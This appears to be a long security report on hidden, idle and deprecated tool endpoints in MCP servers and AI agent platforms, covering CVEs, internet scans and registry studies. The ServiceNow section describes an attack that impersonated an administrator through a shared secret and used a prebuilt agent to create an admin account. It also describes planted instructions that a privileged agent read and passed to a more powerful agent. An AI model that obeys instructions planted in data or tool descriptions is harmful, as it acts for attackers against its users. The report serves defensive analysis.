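A client and an MCP server exchange messages over a channel called a transport. The MCP Python SDK, a kit for building MCP software in Python, included a transport based on WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open between a client, such as a web browser, and a server. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60671 · Pypi · Mcp* (2026) reports that this transport was already deprecated and had never been part of the MCP specification. In this report's terms it was a retired component, but it still accepted calls in any program whose developer had used it, and a caller could use it to reach every tool the server offered.

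Browsers generally let a page from any website open a WebSocket connection to another server. The browser names the page's website in the Origin header, and the server has to refuse sites it does not trust. The SDK had settings for this check, and its SSE and Streamable HTTP transports used them. But according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026), the WebSocket transport did not. A developer who knew about the protection could easily have assumed that it covered all three transports.

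Without the check, a malicious page could connect to the server and call its tools as soon as a victim opened the page, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59950*. This could expose even a server that outside networks cannot reach, because the victim's browser is already inside the network.

The CVE Program's *MCP Python SDK* (2026) scores the flaw at 7.6. That score is not strictly comparable with the 8.8 and the 8.1, which use an older version of the scale. Version 1.28.1 of the SDK fixed the flaw in July 2026, and CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 17 July. The SDK is still maintained, so its users received a fix, unlike users of some archived MCP servers with known flaws.

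Only applications that exposed this deprecated transport were vulnerable, and there may have been few of them. The high download figures for MCP developer kits don't show how many. The flaw is better evidence about maintenance than about exposure, because developers built the right protection and applied it to two other transports but not to this one.

### BodySnatcher and the agent that came with the software

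ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use for IT support, staff requests and similar work. In AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, security researcher Aaron Costello shows how someone with no account could have become an administrator of a customer's system using one administrator's email address. He called the attack BodySnatcher. The underlying flaw, CVE-2025-12420, has a severity score of 9.3, the highest of the cases here.

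The attack combined an authentication flaw with an AI agent that was unexpectedly available. The flaw was in the Virtual Agent API, through which ServiceNow's chatbot receives messages from outside services such as Slack. When ServiceNow opened this API to AI agents, it added new connections that used a shared secret to identify the outside service, and it shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone with the secret could give an employee's email address, and the system would treat the messages as coming from that employee. This bypassed the single sign-on and multi-factor authentication that customers believed protected their accounts.

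AppOmni calls the risk from impersonation alone "relatively minimal". If the customer offered live support, an attacker could message its IT staff in a colleague's name, perhaps asking them to create an account. The attacker could not hold a conversation, because replies went to an address the attacker did not control.

The AI agents made the attack critical. ServiceNow users generally understood that an agent could run outside testing only after someone had deployed it to a channel with the AI features switched on. But Costello found an internal workflow that would run any active agent, even one that nobody had deployed, if the calling user had the necessary permissions. Customers could not open this workflow in ServiceNow's design tool, so an administrator could not easily have learned what it did.

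One such agent, the Record management AI agent, came as an example with ServiceNow's AI application and could create records in any table, including the tables that hold users and their roles. An attacker with an impersonated administrator's permissions could use it to create a new administrator account. The tool required human confirmation, but the agent asked for it in the attacker's own conversation. The attacker never saw the request but could still approve it.

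In the ServiceNow product described in the previous section, the authentication flaw made it likely that the system would accept a harmful call, and the prebuilt agent greatly increased the damage. ServiceNow's separate interface for communication between agents required an account, so without the impersonation, an outsider would have been stopped there. Without a powerful agent to call, the impersonator could only have sent one-way messages to the support desk. AppOmni similarly concludes that agents amplify traditional security flaws. The official record from the CVE Program (2026) classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the agent better than the shared secret.

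AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the shared credentials and removed the agent. It updated the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own copy had to upgrade it themselves. ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix (*ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*).

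The number of customers exposed is uncertain. In TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, Costello argues that "all customers were at risk" because ServiceNow gave the agent to all of them by default. AppOmni's own article, however, lists only particular versions of two applications as vulnerable, and the shared secret worked only where the new connections were active.

It is also unclear whether the agent counts as a dormant operation, because AppOmni does not report how many customers had ever used it. AppOmni recommends removing idle agents, and ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, a tool for overseeing AI systems, flags active agents as "dormant" after more than 90 days without use. The flag would have helped customers who had installed the software months earlier and never used the example agent, but not new customers in their first 90 days or those who used the agent every week.

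The same function is still available in some form. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* (2026), updated in August, describes an agent of that name that can create and update records. Third-party agents now have no access to it unless an administrator turns it on, and the agent has a short list of permitted roles.

AppOmni also found a way to reach powerful agents without impersonating anyone. ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents into teams and let them discover one another. CyberScoop reports that a user with few privileges could plant instructions in data that a more privileged user's agent would later read, and that this agent could then recruit a more powerful one to carry them out. The tests succeeded even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intentional and clarified its documentation, so customers who do not want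 it have to change the configuration themselves.

### Optus, before agents

None of the sources on these flaws reports a victim. The 2022 breach at Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, did have victims, and it began with a dormant web API. The most detailed account comes from allegations in a Federal Court case brought against Optus by the industry regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). ACMA alleged that Optus failed to protect its customers' personal information between 17 and 20 September 2022.

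The regulator described the Optus endpoint as facing the internet yet "dormant and not in use" for an extended period, according to techpartner.news' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*. TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* reports that the endpoint was originally meant to give customers access to information on the Optus website through a subdomain.

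According to Light Reading's *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach*, the domain had been dormant since 2017, and a coding error disabled its access controls in September 2018. If both dates are right, the interface was already idle when it lost its protection. In August 2021 Optus noticed the same error on its main website but did not detect or fix it on the dormant endpoint. ACMA alleges that the company had at least three chances to realise the endpoint was affected too.

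Mobile World Live reports that the attacker obtained the personal information of about 9.5 million current and former customers, and that some of it appeared on the dark web. Optus took the endpoint offline on 21 September, after it had been idle for roughly five years.

According to ACMA, Optus had access controls for the interface but accidentally weakened one of them with a code change. Press reports have often described the interface as having no authentication, as in iTnews' *Optus to answer privacy court case stemming from 2022 data breach*, which calls it "unauthenticated". If ACMA is right, an inventory that listed the endpoint as protected would have been correct until 2018 and wrong for the next four years. A defender would have had to test the endpoint to discover the error, or shut it down.

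### The missing check was often nearby

The Optus case resembles the agent cases in one respect. The company knew what was wrong and had corrected it in one place, but the same fault remained in another. This pattern recurs in further disclosures about agent software:

- **Obot**, a gateway that connects users to MCP servers, correctly left a restricted server out of a user's menus. An advisory published by Corgea describes how a user outside the permitted group could still list and call that server's tools by contacting the gateway directly. If the server held broad credentials for a personnel system, the user could borrow them.
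- **OpenClaw**, an open-source AI agent, filtered its core tools according to the operator's policy and then added bundled tools to the set. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) rates this as medium severity, because it was a local failure to enforce policy and did not let outsiders in.
- **The memory service** had a second flaw of the kind. Seven endpoints for documents lacked the checks that already protected the endpoints for memories, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-50027*. Version 10.67.1 added them, two minor versions after the fix for the MCP endpoint.

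| Software | Where the check existed | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-server-kubernetes | listing tools | calling tools |
| mcp-memory-service | web routes for memories | MCP tool calls; document routes |
| MCP Python SDK | SSE and Streamable HTTP transports | deprecated WebSocket transport |
| ServiceNow | interface for communication between agents | Virtual Agent API |
| Obot | user menus | direct calls to the gateway |
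| OpenClaw | core tools | bundled tools added later |
| Optus (alleged) | main website, after 2021 | dormant endpoint |

In most of these products, the developers had understood the risk and written a suitable check but had not applied it to every route a call could take. ServiceNow fits this pattern less well, because its Virtual Agent API did try to identify callers, but badly. A reviewer who saw the check working on the main route could easily have concluded that the product was safe. The missing coverage may also be why the fixes for the MCP servers could be small. The Kubernetes server already had the filter it needed, and the memory service already had rules for who could write.

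These seven products show that the failure is real and that different developers make the same mistake independently, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common it is. Researchers look for flaws where they can read the code or where a discovery will attract attention, which favours popular open-source projects and large vendors. A company that finds the same mistake in an internal server can fix it without publishing anything. The number of advisories also rises when more people look for flaws, whether or not the software is getting worse.

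The absence of known misuse is also weak evidence. CISA assessed the Kubernetes flaw about an hour after the CVE Program published the record, although the project's advisory had been public for three weeks. It assessed the flaws in the memory service, the Python SDK and ServiceNow within three days of publication. In the BodySnatcher record, CISA entered "none" under exploitation, but ServiceNow's own part noted a proof of concept.

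Later misuse might also go unnoticed, because someone who calls a hidden tool with a valid token sends the same kind of request as a legitimate user. An operator who believes the tool is disabled has little reason to search the logs for it.

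## Internet scans of live tool servers

Advisories show that some servers run tools they should refuse to run, but not how many servers are open to strangers. To estimate that number, researchers scan the internet for MCP servers and record how each one responds.

### How a scan works

A scanner starts with a list of candidate addresses. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to search for text typical of MCP. They found 28,715 candidates.

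Many candidates are not MCP servers, so Zhou and colleagues sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply, about 28% of the total. Two researchers then reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

The scanner can now send a `tools/list` request and store the names and descriptions that come back. Censys, a company that maps the internet, stopped there and did not try to run any tools, according to its *MCP Servers on the Internet*. In "Exposed by Design", Padilla went further and called tools with test inputs to check for flaws.

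The totals depend heavily on when and how researchers count. Censys had found 12,520 MCP services by 28 April 2026, four days after it began collecting data, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Most of that increase presumably came from the scanner finding servers that already existed. One internet address hosted 177 services. When Zhou and colleagues looked closely at 1,118 of the servers they had found, they discarded 387 as duplicates, so their larger total probably counts some deployments more than once.

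Some servers are honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do. Censys concluded that this was most likely true of a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server", which advertised what looked like production passwords and keys. Attackers evidently scan for live tool servers too. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that honeypots run by the security company Wiz recorded attacks on MCP servers and on LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, including command execution and credential theft.

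### What the tool list leaves out

The main limit of a scan is that `tools/list` returns only the tools a server advertises. In the example with thirteen tools, a scan would find tools 1 to 8 and miss tools 9 to 12, which include all three shadow operations. A scan would also have missed the hidden `kubectl_delete` tool on mcp-server-kubernetes.

A list of tools can also overstate the danger. Censys points out that a tool named `shell_exec` may be a dummy or may need another token before it does anything.

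A scanner also cannot tell whether a tool is idle, because only the operator sees the server's traffic, or whether it is undocumented, because only the defender has the defender's records. It cannot reach servers on private networks or on a user's own machine, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. These scans therefore count servers where a stranger could reach a shadow or zombie operation if one existed, but they do not directly count such operations.

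A login requirement can also hide a server's tool list from scans. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 remote addresses from the official MCP registry and from Smithery, a commercial directory that also hosts servers. Of the 76 that accepted a connection, 63 required credentials before showing any tools, 7 showed their tools without them, and 6 failed in other ways. The login blocks inspectors as well as attackers, so a company considering one of those 63 servers cannot check its tools without first getting an account.

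### How many servers ask for credentials

Padilla gathered candidate servers from eleven sources, including certificate logs, code-hosting sites, package registries and MCP directories. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them with a purpose-built program called Corvus. Of those 414, 91.8% lacked OAuth, the standard way for a user to log in and grant a program limited access to an account.

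That figure does not measure how many servers are open to anyone, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla reports the number of servers that exposed tools to callers with no credentials for only one run, in which 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, did so. Padilla also excluded from the tests any server that answered with an authentication error, and states that testing covered only servers that required no authentication, so the tested sample will contain few OAuth servers, however common they are in the wider population.

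Zhou and colleagues give a better estimate because their sample includes servers that required credentials. They found no authentication on 40.55% of servers, fixed tokens or API keys on 29%, and OAuth on 30.45%. About 70% of their servers lacked OAuth, compared with 91.8% of Padilla's.

| Study | Servers counted | Lacked OAuth | Open without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 70% | 41% |
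| Padilla | 414 tested; 464 in one run | 92% of those tested | 23% of that run |
| Sohail | 76 reachable registry addresses | not reported | 9% |

Sohail's low figure is mostly due to Smithery's policy of requiring a login for the servers it hosts. Smithery hosted 56 of the 76 reachable addresses. Of the other 20, 7 (35%) were open, which is close to the share Zhou and colleagues found. This suggests that the hosting platform's default matters more than how careful each developer is, although Sohail notes that careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery.

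The number of open servers has probably grown. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported roughly 1,000 in December 2025, citing the security company Bitsight, and Zhou and colleagues counted 3,233 in a study published in May 2026. Different counting methods may explain some of the difference.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one server, which its owner had meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

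Zhou and colleagues ran full tests on 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common type, present in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets new programs register themselves with a server automatically. The researchers could test only servers that offered this feature and let outsiders complete a login, so the result cannot be generalized to all 2,428 OAuth servers in the study.

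The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have since deprecated dynamic client registration. It still accepts requests because the maintainers kept it for older software, and they intend to remove it in a later version.

### Shell tools and confirmed flaws

A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer, so a tool that opens one to the internet can give a stranger control of the machine. Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered shell access without authentication. The count is based on what the tools advertised, and Padilla sent only harmless test commands.

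Censys also reports the number 687, but as a count of services rather than tools. It used patterns in tool names to identify services that offered control of the underlying system, which includes managing processes as well as running commands. Only about 90 of these services had tools with names as plain as `run_command`. Neither source explains why the numbers match, and because they count different things, one does not confirm the other.

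One server in the Censys data, named mac-bridge, appeared to run on a personal laptop. It advertised a full shell and clipboard access. If the owner uses the laptop for work, those tools are very likely shadow operations for the employer, because a security team would have little reason to record them.

Testing how tools behave provides stronger evidence than reading their names. Padilla confirmed 68 reportable flaws by hand. In one server, a document search passed the caller's text into a database query without sanitizing it. In another, a tool for fetching web pages did not check the address, so a caller could point it at an internal cloud service that issues credentials. Padilla inferred this from timing, because the request took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and did not collect any credentials. Both servers openly advertised the flawed tools.

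Manual checks matter because automated scanners raise many false alarms. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the sampled alerts were real. Padilla has not yet measured how often Corvus is wrong, so the 68 confirmed flaws are more reliable than Corvus's automated counts, such as the 47 servers it flagged for suspicious tool descriptions.

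### Old protocol versions that still get an answer

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the opening handshake, but servers may still accept it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured how many do. They drew 1,000 remote server entries at random from the official registry and contacted each on 24 October and 24 November. Each time they sent one old-style handshake and one new-style request, without credentials, and ran no tools.

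| Response | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old handshake only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New request only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required, unreachable or unclear | 374 | 451 |

Operators were adding the new protocol while keeping the old one. Among servers whose version the researchers could read, the share that accepted only the old handshake fell from 80% to 73%, but the share that accepted it at all, alone or alongside the new request, was 95% in both months.

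Of the 422 entries that accepted only the old handshake in October and were readable again in November, 27 had begun to accept both kinds of request, and none had dropped the handshake. Sixteen of the 27 shared a domain, so a single operator may have changed them all. Much of the fall from 499 to 400 handshake-only entries was unrelated to upgrades, because 46 of the entries were on one host whose connections failed in November.

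Some servers are several versions behind. Of the 523 that completed the handshake in November, 17 answered with the first version of the protocol, from November 2024, and 103 with the version from March 2025. A scanner that relies only on the handshake will miss the 26 servers that have dropped it.

Whether an old version that still works is a zombie depends on what its owner has decided. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification explicitly allows a server to support both old and new clients. According to the Model Context Protocol draft, old clients cannot move to the new protocol by themselves, so a server that drops the old handshake cuts them off. Many clients still depend on that handshake. The official TypeScript kit's client uses it by default, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to the kit, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

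pgEdge's *mcp spec compliance* documents a server that supports both on purpose, and adds that adopting the July revision in full did not require its makers to remove anything. That is compatibility by any reasonable definition. For the 400 servers that accept only the handshake, the word "zombie" fits even less well, since the old version is the only way in and may be busy all day.

The case is less clear for the 123 servers that accept both routes. If nobody has used the old route for months, it is dormant, but confirming that requires the operator's logs. Wang and colleagues also note that the specification sets no date for retiring the old versions, so the overlap has no fixed end.

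The old route matters for security if it has weaker checks than the new one. Wang and colleagues found a possible sign of this. In November, 24 servers completed the old handshake without credentials but answered the new request with an authentication error. Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias had warned that a caller might reach weaker code by declaring an old version, and that looks possible on these servers. But completing a handshake does not run a tool, and some of the 24 may require a login at the next step.

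Supporting two protocol versions also creates new ways to make mistakes. A pgEdge server has to work out which version each request is using. Its developers describe a case in which a client could declare the new version in a header but omit it from the message itself, and the server would silently handle the request under the old protocol. They added a check to catch such requests, which any security control that applies only to the new protocol would otherwise have missed.

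### Expired addresses that anyone can register

A registry entry can remain listed after the server it points to is gone. OX Security reviewed 15,465 publicly indexed MCP servers on 5,095 hostnames and found that 2.3% of the hostnames, or about 117, no longer led to a server. Six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

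A dead address sounds harmless, and for most purposes it is. In the example with thirteen tools it corresponds to tool 13, which is on record but cannot run. The danger comes from agents that still have the address in their configuration:

1. A company configures an agent to use a server by its hostname.
2. The server's owner shuts it down and later lets the domain registration lapse. The agent's calls fail, and perhaps nobody notices.
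3. A stranger registers the domain and sets up a server of their own under the same hostname.
4. The agent's next request goes to the stranger, along with any fixed key stored in the configuration.

Encryption does not prevent this, because a browser or agent checks that a server controls the name it claims, and the stranger does control it. The stranger can also plant instructions in the tool names and descriptions that the model will read. If the agent's user approved the original server, the host application may not request approval again. The company's records would not show the change either, because the hostname in them is still correct.

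The July revision of the Model Context Protocol bars clients from reusing credentials from one login service with another. This should help if the stranger sets up a different login service, but a client that uses a fixed key will still send it with the request.

OX sells security products, and its research lead wrote the article, which ends by promoting a report and a webinar. The counts are simple enough for others to repeat, but their scope is uncertain because the article mentions five registries, while *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names only three for the same 15,465 servers.

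OX's article also does not report whether any agent still calls the six expired domains. They make up only 0.1% of the hostnames, but an attacker could buy all six for at most $72 a year, and the harm from each depends on who is still configured to use it. A company can look up the domains in its own agents' configurations far more easily than a researcher can estimate from outside how many agents are still configured to use an expired one.

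### Why servers vanish while the risk remains

Padilla found that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, or 41.6%, were gone three days later. This seems inconsistent with the worry that forgotten software stays online indefinitely, and it might suggest that neglected servers disappear on their own.

The average combines short-lived and long-lived servers. If 40 of every 100 servers were weekend experiments and the other 60 stayed up for years, a scan would show that 40% vanished in three days, even though most of the servers would last. Padilla's data fit this pattern. Only 9 of the 41 servers rated critical (22%) had gone, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla suggests that the critical servers last longer because people use them for real work, although 41 servers is a small sample.

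Scan results also depend on the kind of list that researchers start from. Padilla's sources included sites where developers put up temporary previews. Wang and colleagues sampled only active registry entries. They could read 626 of them in October, but 86 of those (14%) had become unreadable a month later. Excluding the one host that failed, the loss was about 7%.

A server that drops out of a scan may have shut down, but its owner may also have added a login or moved the same flawed code to a new address. Padilla cautions that disappearance alone does not prove anyone fixed the problem.

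Registry entries often remain after their servers have gone. Of the 86 entries that became unreadable in the study by Wang and colleagues, 78 were still listed in the registry at the same address. In Sohail's sample, 103 of the 179 listed addresses could not be reached. New entries also arrive quickly. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 7,057 remote-only servers in the official registry on 14 July and 12,004 on 22 August. Rapid turnover therefore leaves a growing number of dead addresses that agents may still have in their settings.

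Three of the 86 entries had moved to new addresses, and their registry records had changed to match. The old addresses still responded and asked for credentials, so outsiders can't tell whether the tools behind the login still run.

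## Studies of source code and tool registries

Source code can reveal tools that a live server doesn't list and actions that no description mentions, which a scan of the server would miss. A registry's past versions show how often its entries change and how rarely anyone removes them.

Reading the code would reveal tools 9 to 12 in the example with thirteen tools, and it would have exposed the missing check in mcp-server-kubernetes. But a tool's presence in the code doesn't prove that a caller can run it. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counts 19 reported issues in which tools existed in the code but clients could not properly find or use them. Attackers may have been unable to reach some of those tools too.

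### The 2025 collection

Two later studies took code from a 2025 collection. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, gathered entries from six marketplaces (websites that list MCP software) between 26 July and 12 September 2025. They judged 8,656 of the 17,630 entries (49.1%) valid. Most of the others were placeholders, copies of other projects or abandoned work.

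The researchers made these judgments using automated rules, which excluded repositories that contained only a first commit (a saved change to the code), unmodified copies, and projects with no commit for twelve months. They checked 500 entries by hand and found that the rules identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

The twelve-month rule is odd because Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024, so no server written for it could have gone a year without a commit by September 2025. Yet the study reports that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, which is hard to explain. Even a correct "abandoned" label describes only the development of the code, and a project that nobody has edited for a year may still receive calls every day.

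The finding is now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues counted 49,562 records in the official MCP registry on 24 October 2026, and nobody has repeated the marketplace count for those records. But later studies of tool descriptions and authorization used the 2025 collection, so their results partly describe software from that early period.

### Tools that do more than their descriptions

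A model chooses a tool by reading its description and cannot inspect the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two disagree. They call a tool inconsistent under this condition:

> function described ≠ function performed, or effects produced ⊈ effects disclosed

The symbol ⊈ means "is not contained in". A weather tool that also saves each user's searches fails the second test even if its forecasts are perfect.

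The program DCIChecker recognises four common ways of registering a tool in Python. For each tool, it collects the main function, the project's own helper functions up to three layers deep, and any sensitive calls, such as those that send data over the network. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares this code with the tool's description.

The program questions the model about each tool twice because the wording of the question affects the answer. It uses one prompt to ask whether the description and code are consistent, another to ask whether they are inconsistent, and a third to settle any disagreement. On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent ones with the consistency prompt alone. With the inconsistency prompt, it found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were actually consistent.

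The program flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the share was 11.2%. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, and 183 accounted for 60% of the cases.

| Description | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| Submits a trade after the user approves it | Submits the trade without asking |
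| Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Converts a PDF on the user's own machine | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that described more functionality than the code provided. As with tool 13, the dead entry, the record describes something that cannot run. Often the only result is a failed task, but in the trading tool the missing feature was a safeguard.

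Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools, which is 2.5% of all those collected. More tools may have had undeclared side effects, because the study counted each tool only under its main fault and some had several.

To check the results, the researchers sampled 200 tools the program had flagged and 200 it had cleared. Two of the researchers labelled each tool independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases. The program caught 97% of the inconsistent tools in the sample.

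That percentage overstates how well the program did on the full collection, where cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If the program missed 5 in every 200 of the 15,123 tools it cleared, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools. About 1,830 of its 1,907 alarms would be correct, so it would have caught about 83% of all inconsistent tools. The true share of inconsistent tools among those with descriptions would then be closer to 13% than to the published 11.2%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five missed cases, but it suggests that the published rate is not inflated.

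### Why a side effect is not a shadow operation

The PDF converter is a documented operation with an undeclared side effect. The server lists the tool, and a company may have approved it by name. The upload happens whenever someone converts a file, but it is not a separate operation, because an operation is an action that a caller can request and no caller can request the upload alone. An undeclared side effect still resembles a shadow operation in that no record mentions it, so nobody responsible for security is likely to have considered it.

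The distinction affects which defence will work. Comparing the server's tools with the company's records will reveal a shadow operation but will not flag the PDF converter. Call-time authorization can refuse a request for a shadow operation, but if it lets a user convert a file, it also allows the upload. Blocking the server's connections to unapproved addresses would stop the upload, but not a shadow operation that deletes local files.

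Side effects also require no attacker or guessed name, because ordinary use triggers them, whereas a shadow operation has no effect until someone calls it.

Some cases are borderline, such as Shi and colleagues' example of a tool described as searching local files that also searches cloud storage. If the cloud search always runs, it is part of the same operation. If a caller could choose it through an undocumented setting, it would be a separate action, and it would make sense for a defender to treat it as a shadow operation.

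### Permission that outlasts the caller

A server may check a user's permission once and then run tools for anyone else who connects. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this "caller identity confusion" in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. In one of their examples, a server signs in to Slack with a powerful credential when it starts and uses that credential for every later call, whoever makes it. A forgotten tool on such a server would have the same access.

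To detect the problem, the researchers had to find what they call the execution-trigger point, where a `tools/call` request starts running a particular tool. A conventional program has a fixed starting point, but an MCP server may pass the request through several layers of code before the tool runs, and each developer arranges those layers differently.

Their program, MCPAuthChecker, follows every path from that point to a sensitive action, such as running a command, changing a file or contacting another service. It looks for a check on the current call along each path and ignores checks elsewhere in the server. If the code contains authorization logic but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server on the researchers' machine and sends a test call. If the call succeeds without a new authorization step, the earlier permission was enough.

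Of 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, the program judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure. Adding up the study's counts for each category of server gives this breakdown:

| What the code does | Servers | Share of 6,137 |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks authorization | 1,279 | 20.8% |
| Checks once, stores the result and reuses it | 242 | 3.9% |
| Checks while running, but incompletely or from stored state | 1,639 | 26.7% |

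The rows add up to more than 2,846 because some servers have more than one fault. The study also counts 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Without those 737, the insecure share is 52.7%.

The researchers tested no live deployments, so these figures do not show that strangers can use half of all MCP servers. The program uses a proxy to send local servers the same kind of request as remote ones. It can label a server "insecure" even if only the owner's software can reach it, though such a server may have little need to tell callers apart.

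The labels also contain errors. Huang and colleagues report that authorization detection missed 8% to 10% of cases and had a false-positive rate of 4% to 5%. They attribute the misses to the many ways developers write authorization. If that means the program sometimes overlooks a valid check, some of the servers it labeled insecure were safe.

The researchers also examined a smaller set of 87 MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, and found that 8 (9%) had authentication problems serious enough that an attacker could run commands remotely. Two of the eight already had CVE identifiers for similar issues. The 9% and the 46.4% measure different things because remote command execution is only one possible consequence of authentication problems.

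The study did not compare tools with anyone's records, so it did not measure how many were shadow operations. But if a hidden tool is on a server with one of these faults, it may accept calls from anyone who knows its name and can connect.

### A registry that does not record tools

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue where developers publish their servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) uses a full copy of the registry made in August 2026, consisting of 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records dating back to September 2025. None of those records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. A server can therefore gain a tool that deletes files without any change to its registry entry.

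If a company treats the registry as its specification and holds no other record, every tool on the server is a shadow operation, because the entry documents the server but none of its operations. Source code can supply part of the missing record. Kraishan's software recovered 69,027 tool declarations from 4,238 code repositories. But of the 17,190 servers whose entries gave a usable GitHub address, 2,548 (15%) pointed to a repository that no longer existed. The published software may still install and run, but outsiders can't read its code at that address.

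Kraishan could measure changes only in the fields that the registry records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changes to their description, software packages or remote address, which is 21% of all 21,643 servers. In 40.6% of the 8,900, at least one change was "silent", meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. For most of these servers, only the description had changed.

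More worrying are the 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) that kept their names but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry, and existing users get no notice of either. The old host might also keep accepting calls, which registry data would not show.

Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security alert, but this is weak evidence that the changes themselves were dangerous. When Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's alerts by hand, only 56% were correct, and only 17% of the command injection alerts were. One person did all the labelling. The comparison also did not adjust for code size, although larger projects produced more alerts and may change more often.

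### Entries that stay while servers change

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, observed the same registry 120 times between 30 April and 28 July 2026. During those 89 days it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers. Bharti had enough observations to track 18,748 of them, and the entries for 75.2% of those never changed.

On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. It is tempting to work out from this how many would change in a month:

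> 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

But when Bharti followed the same servers for 30 days, only 11.9% changed. The formula assumes every server is equally likely to change each day, while in practice a few change repeatedly. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

Bharti observed only the registry's text, not the tools, so an unchanged entry doesn't show that the server stayed the same. Developers did state a tool count in the descriptions of 861 servers. Over the 89 days these counts rose 248 times and fell 17 times, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. If the developers' counts are roughly right, a defender who saved a tool list in April and never updated it would have missed many additions, and each missing tool would be a shadow operation.

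Entries also rarely disappear from the registry. By the end of the study, only 133 servers were missing, equal to 0.7% of the final total, even though live probes have found that many listed servers soon stop responding. A registry listing is therefore weak evidence that anyone still runs the server.

Defenders' records go out of date too. Bharti runs a scanner that assesses registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts (4%) concerned text that the registry no longer published. About half of those were already out of date when issued, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

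Bharti tested a policy of re-checking the servers whose descriptions had changed most often in the past. With enough capacity to re-check 5% of servers, the policy caught only about a fifth of the previously listed servers whose descriptions changed next, and it missed all newly listed servers. Bharti recommends re-checking a description whenever its text changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry.

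### Tools that new releases drop

Software packages keep a fuller history than the registry because each release contains its own tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. By the latest versions, developers had deprecated 22.1% of the servers' original tools and modified another 32.5%. These percentages cover each server's whole release history and are not annual rates.

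In this study, "deprecated" seems to include removal, because the researchers define the pattern as "deprecation and removal". They also describe the tools as "deleted or replaced", so some may have continued under other names.

Removing a tool from a new release does not remove it from copies that people have already installed. Suppose a server's first release has ten tools and its latest drops two of them. A company that never updated can still run all ten. The two dropped tools are retired operations that still accept calls, and if the company's documentation follows the latest release, they are also shadow operations.

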